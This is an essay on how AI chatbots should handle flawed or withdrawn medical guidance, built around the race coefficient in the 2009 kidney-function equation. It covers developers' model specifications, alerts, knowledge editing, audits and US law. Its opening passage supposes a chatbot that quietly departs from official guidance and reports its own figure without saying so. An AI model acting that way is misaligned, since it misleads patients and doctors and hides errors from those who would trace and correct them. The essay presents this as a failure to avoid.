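A doctor who wrongly rejects a guideline harms her own patients, and colleagues may notice. A widely used chatbot that makes the same mistake repeats it to everyone who asks, and users may not notice the pattern because each sees only one conversation.

It is worse still if the model departs from guidance without saying so. Suppose the chatbot had given the man 18.4 and called it his eGFR. His doctor, looking at 21.4, would not have known why the numbers differed, and if the chatbot had been wrong, nobody could have found the other patients it had misled. Errors that come from following a guideline are easier to trace. Because everyone knew the formula and many laboratory results still existed, transplant hospitals could look for patients whom the race coefficient had delayed. Tracing an error doesn't settle who is responsible for it, though. A society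 that issues bad guidance, a developer whose model repeats it and a doctor who acts on it can each blame the others.

The history of the race coefficient is a reason to check particular claims, but it is also useful to people who reject sound medicine. An opponent of vaccines can point out that experts endorsed a faulty formula for two decades while a few outsiders doubted it. Those doubts, however, concerned one number in one formula and came from GFR measurements that anyone could look up.

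That suggests a minimum standard for dissent. A model should raise a doubt only if it can name the measurement behind it, the patients it applies to and the result that would remove it. For the man in 2018, these would be the validation studies done abroad, patients recorded as Black whose eGFR is near a threshold, and a cystatin C or measured GFR result above 20. Someone who thinks that all guidelines are corrupt cannot meet this standard. The standard would not stop every crank, because some cite specific small studies and have an answer to each objection.

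Wu and colleagues found that models were not very good at telling sound recommendations from plausible false ones. Newer models may do better, but a model with that record should not overrule a guideline on its own. Models' own kidney estimates were not a good substitute for the official ones either. The formula that Han and colleagues recovered from GPT-4 would have given the man in our example an estimate of 27.2.

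### Which questions are for patients and institutions?

A model should say how close 21.4 is to the man's true GFR as accurately as the evidence allows, because that is a factual question. He should decide whether to join the list early, which involves tests and eventual surgery. He should also decide whether to state his race on a form, as even Levey and other defenders of the equation accepted.

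The threshold of 20 is different, because moving it changes other people's places in the queue. Neither an individual patient nor a chatbot should set it. The transplant network has to make that decision in public and be accountable for it. Likewise, the societies and laboratories that adopt an equation have to decide how to divide its error between groups.

People often confuse these questions. A critic who calls the coefficient "racist" may mean that it is inaccurate, that doctors should never use race, or that its errors affect people who already receive worse care. A model can separate these claims and describe the evidence for the first. For the others, it can explain what each side values and who has the authority to decide. A model that avoided the subject as too political would fail to give the man facts about his kidneys.

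### What developers ask of their models

*Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives the most explicit permission to disagree with official bodies. Claude should match its confidence to the evidence, even where that puts it "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It should also "disagree with experts when it has good reason to", and Anthropic considers deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy a breach of honesty.

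Other parts of the document limit how Claude should use this freedom. Anthropic wants it to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One reason is that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its opinions could affect society as a whole. Together, these instructions favour telling the man about both results and leaving the decision to him and his doctors.

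In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear. By the same reasoning, Claude could calculate an eGFR with the 2009 equation without endorsing its race coefficient. That calculation is enough for a student checking homework. But Anthropic asks for more care where harm is possible, as with alternative medicine, and a patient asking about a transplant seems to be such a case.

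Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might send a given message and choose its answer as a policy for all of them. Most people who asked about their eGFR in 2018 would have been far from any threshold, and a lecture on the race coefficient would only have distracted them. For 60-year-old men recorded as Black, the coefficient affected transplant eligibility only within a narrow range of creatinine levels. A sensible policy would be to raise doubts about the coefficient when they could change what someone does next.

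The question is harder when a hospital builds its own product on a model. If a hospital had instructed Claude to use the official equation, Anthropic would generally want it to comply. However, Claude should not follow a business's instructions to withhold information from users in ways that damage their interests. Whether leaving out the 18.4 would do that is a judgement call, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* does not discuss a case like it. On the document's web page, Anthropic calls it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, but adds that some models built for specialized uses do not fully fit it, and a medical model could be one of them.

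OpenAI published the current version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The new version is organized around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes following relevant professional norms.

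In 2018, professional norms favoured giving the race-adjusted result, while honesty about uncertainty favoured mentioning the problem with the adjustment. Reporting the official number with the evidence of the problem satisfies both. A model that followed only professional norms would have reported 21.4 without that evidence.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The passage is about models that guess what people really want, so it does not directly address a model that doubts a medical equation. But OpenAI's advice to bring up overlooked consequences and leave the decision to the person would suit that case too. Mowshowitz sees the Spec as a set of rules for action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character. He also complains that many of its new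 examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. A medical formula that is official and widely used but somewhat wrong would make a better example.

Truth-seeking had its own heading in earlier versions. When OpenAI announced a revision in February 2025, it listed "Seek the truth together" among the main principles and compared the model to a high-integrity human assistant. The version that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025, since replaced, also had a rule that models should give people medical information but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In OpenAI's example, a user gets dizzy when standing up. The good answer names the typical cause and describes when to see a doctor, while the bad one only gives a diagnosis.

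The same version had a fairness rule that a model should not treat people differently because of protected traits "unless legally or contextually required". OpenAI illustrated it with two identical proofs, one from Mike and one from Maria, which should get the same score. But a supporter of the race coefficient would have said that the context required interpreting two identical blood tests differently by race, because the official equation included race. The rule doesn't settle the dispute, since people disagreed about whether the context required race.

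### Dates, versions and alerts

After guidance changes, a model needs to learn which statements no longer apply. Most medical documents do not include that information, and the societies that issue guidance are the ones that can add it. The table shows what a useful record for the 2009 kidney equation might contain.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommended by | KDIGO (2012), National Kidney Foundation (2014) |
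| Replaced in the United States | 23 September 2021 |
| Replacement | Race-free creatinine equation, with every coefficient changed |
| Data behind it | 8,254 people in ten studies, nearly a third of them Black |
| Overlap with earlier evidence | Includes the MDRD patients |
| Checks in other populations | Estimates too high in several African studies |

Fairly good evidence supports adding the date on which advice lapsed, since it made the larger models switch reliably in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues. But that date exists only after a revision. The last three fields could have helped a model earlier, by showing whom the researchers had measured and where the equation had failed. Nobody appears to have tested whether models use such fields well.

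A record also has to reach the models. When a society withdraws guidance, it could alert AI developers and the companies that make medical record systems. A developer could then mark the old documents in its search tools the same day and add a short notice to the model's instructions, without waiting for the next round of training. Hospitals that run their own copies of a model would have to do this themselves, because the developer cannot update a copy they have already downloaded.

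No study seems to have tested alerts of this kind, but the history of the kidney equations suggests that they have both value and limits. The National Kidney Foundation changed its calculators at once in 2021, but laboratories have sometimes taken years to switch. Alerts can similarly go unread for a long time if nobody has to act on them.

The alert's wording also matters, because models often detect that advice has changed but leave out part of the change, as Zeng and colleagues found. "Stop using the race coefficient" could lead a model to calculate 18.4 for the man in our example, the mistake some hospitals made. The alert should give the whole new equation and a worked answer, 19.8, so that developers can check their models against it.

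### Can developers edit one fact?

Developers can also try to edit what a model has stored directly. Knowledge-editing methods identify some of the numerical weights that produce an answer, then adjust them so that the same question leads to a new answer, ideally without changing anything else. This takes much less computation than retraining the model and seems well suited to replacing a single equation.

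The evidence on editing is discouraging so far. In the cancer-staging experiment by Huang and colleagues, editing made a small model more accurate but badly lowered its score on a general clinical test. Ordinary further training did not cause such a drop. Larger models might tolerate editing better.

The race coefficient would be hard to edit out of a model because the model has learned it in many forms: a number in a formula, thousands of worked examples, an explanation about muscle, and perhaps a tendency to give higher estimates when a prompt contains the word "Black". Editing what the model has learned about the formula might leave that tendency untouched. An edit could also go too far, for example by causing the model to generate claims that the coefficient never existed, which would mislead anyone using the model to read old records.

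Developers should therefore test more than the edited sentence. The questions in this table would catch several kinds of failure, whether the developer edited the model, retrained it or added a notice.

| Question after the update | Correct answer | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| What is the eGFR of a 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.4? | 19.8 | Using the old equation (21.4) or only dropping its coefficient (18.4) |
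| Should a doctor multiply a Black patient's eGFR by 1.159? | No | Accepting the old answer alongside the new one |
| What did the 2009 equation give for this man? | 21.4 | Losing the history |
| Is creatinine higher, on average, in Black Americans with the same measured GFR? | Yes | Rejecting the finding along with the rule |
| Do the thoracic surgeons' risk calculators use race? | Yes | Extending the change to other formulas |

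### Repeated audits

A developer that passes such a test once has to run it again after every update, because a new version can lose what an old one learned. OpenAI already measures how closely its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. OpenAI reports these rates:

| Model | Compliance with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
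| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The later models follow the Spec more closely than GPT-4o did, but GPT-5.4 Thinking scored two points lower than GPT-5 Thinking. A gap that small may be noise, but it is a good reason not to assume that a newer model has kept every improvement. The rates cover all the behaviour OpenAI asks for, so they don't measure how well any model handles doubtful or withdrawn medical guidance.

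An audit for the race coefficient would be cheap. The auditor describes each invented patient twice, once as Black and once as White, and compares the logarithms of the two estimates. Suppose each answer scatters by about 15% around the model's typical answer for that patient. With 100 pairs, the average difference has a standard error of about:

0.15 × √2 ÷ √100 = 0.021

The 2009 coefficient is 0.148 on this scale, seven times the standard error, so a test with 100 pairs would easily detect it. Detecting a 2% adjustment would take about 460 pairs. Either test is small enough for hospitals to run themselves whenever a supplier changes the model, which matters because the supplier may not know how the hospital words its prompts.

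These audits find models that depart from current guidance. Finding guidance that is wrong requires comparing its results with measured GFR or patients' outcomes. Developers rarely have those data, so medical societies and agencies that fund research would have to pay for the comparison.

### How could clinicians and patients report errors?

The kidney reform began with a student's question in a lecture, which a specialist was willing to look into. A patient who notices something odd in a chatbot's answer usually has no specialist to ask. A reporting channel would have to send each problem to the organization that can fix it. A developer can correct a model that uses the old equation in 2026. But if a model had correctly used the official equation in 2018, the complaint would have belonged with the kidney societies, because quietly changing the model would have left every laboratory report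 unchanged.

A useful report would include the question, the answer, the date, the model's version and the reason for the doubt. Developers could publish the reports they forward, so that people would notice if a medical society ignored a recurring problem. They would have to read the reasons as well as count the reports, since a hundred reports from people who saw the same video are not independent evidence. There seems to be no published evaluation of whether reports from clinicians or patients have led developers to correct medical advice.

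### Could there be a look-back for AI advice?

Correcting a model helps later users but not people who have already acted on its advice. The transplant look-back, the nearest precedent, depended on old laboratory results that many patients could not produce. A look-back on AI advice would need its own records of the patient's data, the equation, the model's version and the answer.

This is feasible inside a hospital. If the medical record stored those items, staff could search for every patient whose result crosses a threshold under the new equation. The hospital would be responsible for contacting those patients, but would not need to contact the much larger number whose care would have been the same.

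A look-back is harder for a chatbot that people use at home. The developer may not know who the users are, many will have deleted their conversations, and keeping medical questions for years so that someone can search them later would seriously intrude on privacy. As a compromise, developers could let people opt in to corrections and store only the topic and date of each question. No developer appears to have done a look-back after a medical body withdrew guidance, so nobody knows how many people it would reach or whether they would act on the message.

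### What does American law require?

A federal rule applies directly to clinical formulas that use race. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in May 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. One section, 45 CFR 92.210, covers "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, the term includes paper flowcharts as well as software.

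*45 CFR 92.210* (2024), as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires hospitals and other covered organizations to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. The rule does not ban race from formulas, so a hospital could keep the surgeons' risk calculators if it had examined that risk and made reasonable efforts to reduce it.

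Organizations had to comply by 1 May 2025. That year the American College of Radiology warned that changing priorities, a reorganization at HHS and the removal of online guidance had made it less clear whether the government would enforce the rule. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health* (2026) lists those parts, which concern gender identity, and confirms that the other provisions remain in force. Section 92.210 is not among the parts struck down.

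In a press release on 1 June 2026, HHS said its Office for Civil Rights would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination based on race, age and disability. Anyone who believes a federally funded health programme has discriminated against them can file a complaint with that office, but this process does not cover medical errors in general. A promise to enforce the rule is weaker evidence than actual cases about decision tools would be.

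The rule suits a formula that takes race as an input better than it suits a language model. A language model reads a whole clinical note, which may mention race anywhere, and a list of its inputs would not show whether it implicitly adjusts for race. A hospital that took the first duty seriously would have to test the model on pairs of patients who differ only in race. The duties fall on the organization that provides care, so they do not apply when a patient consults a chatbot at home, and a developer does not take on a hospital's duties by selling it a model.

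The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision software as medical devices. A 2016 law exempts software that makes recommendations to clinicians if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The review requirement makes errors easier to notice, but it would not have stopped the race coefficient, because doctors could already read the formula in a journal.
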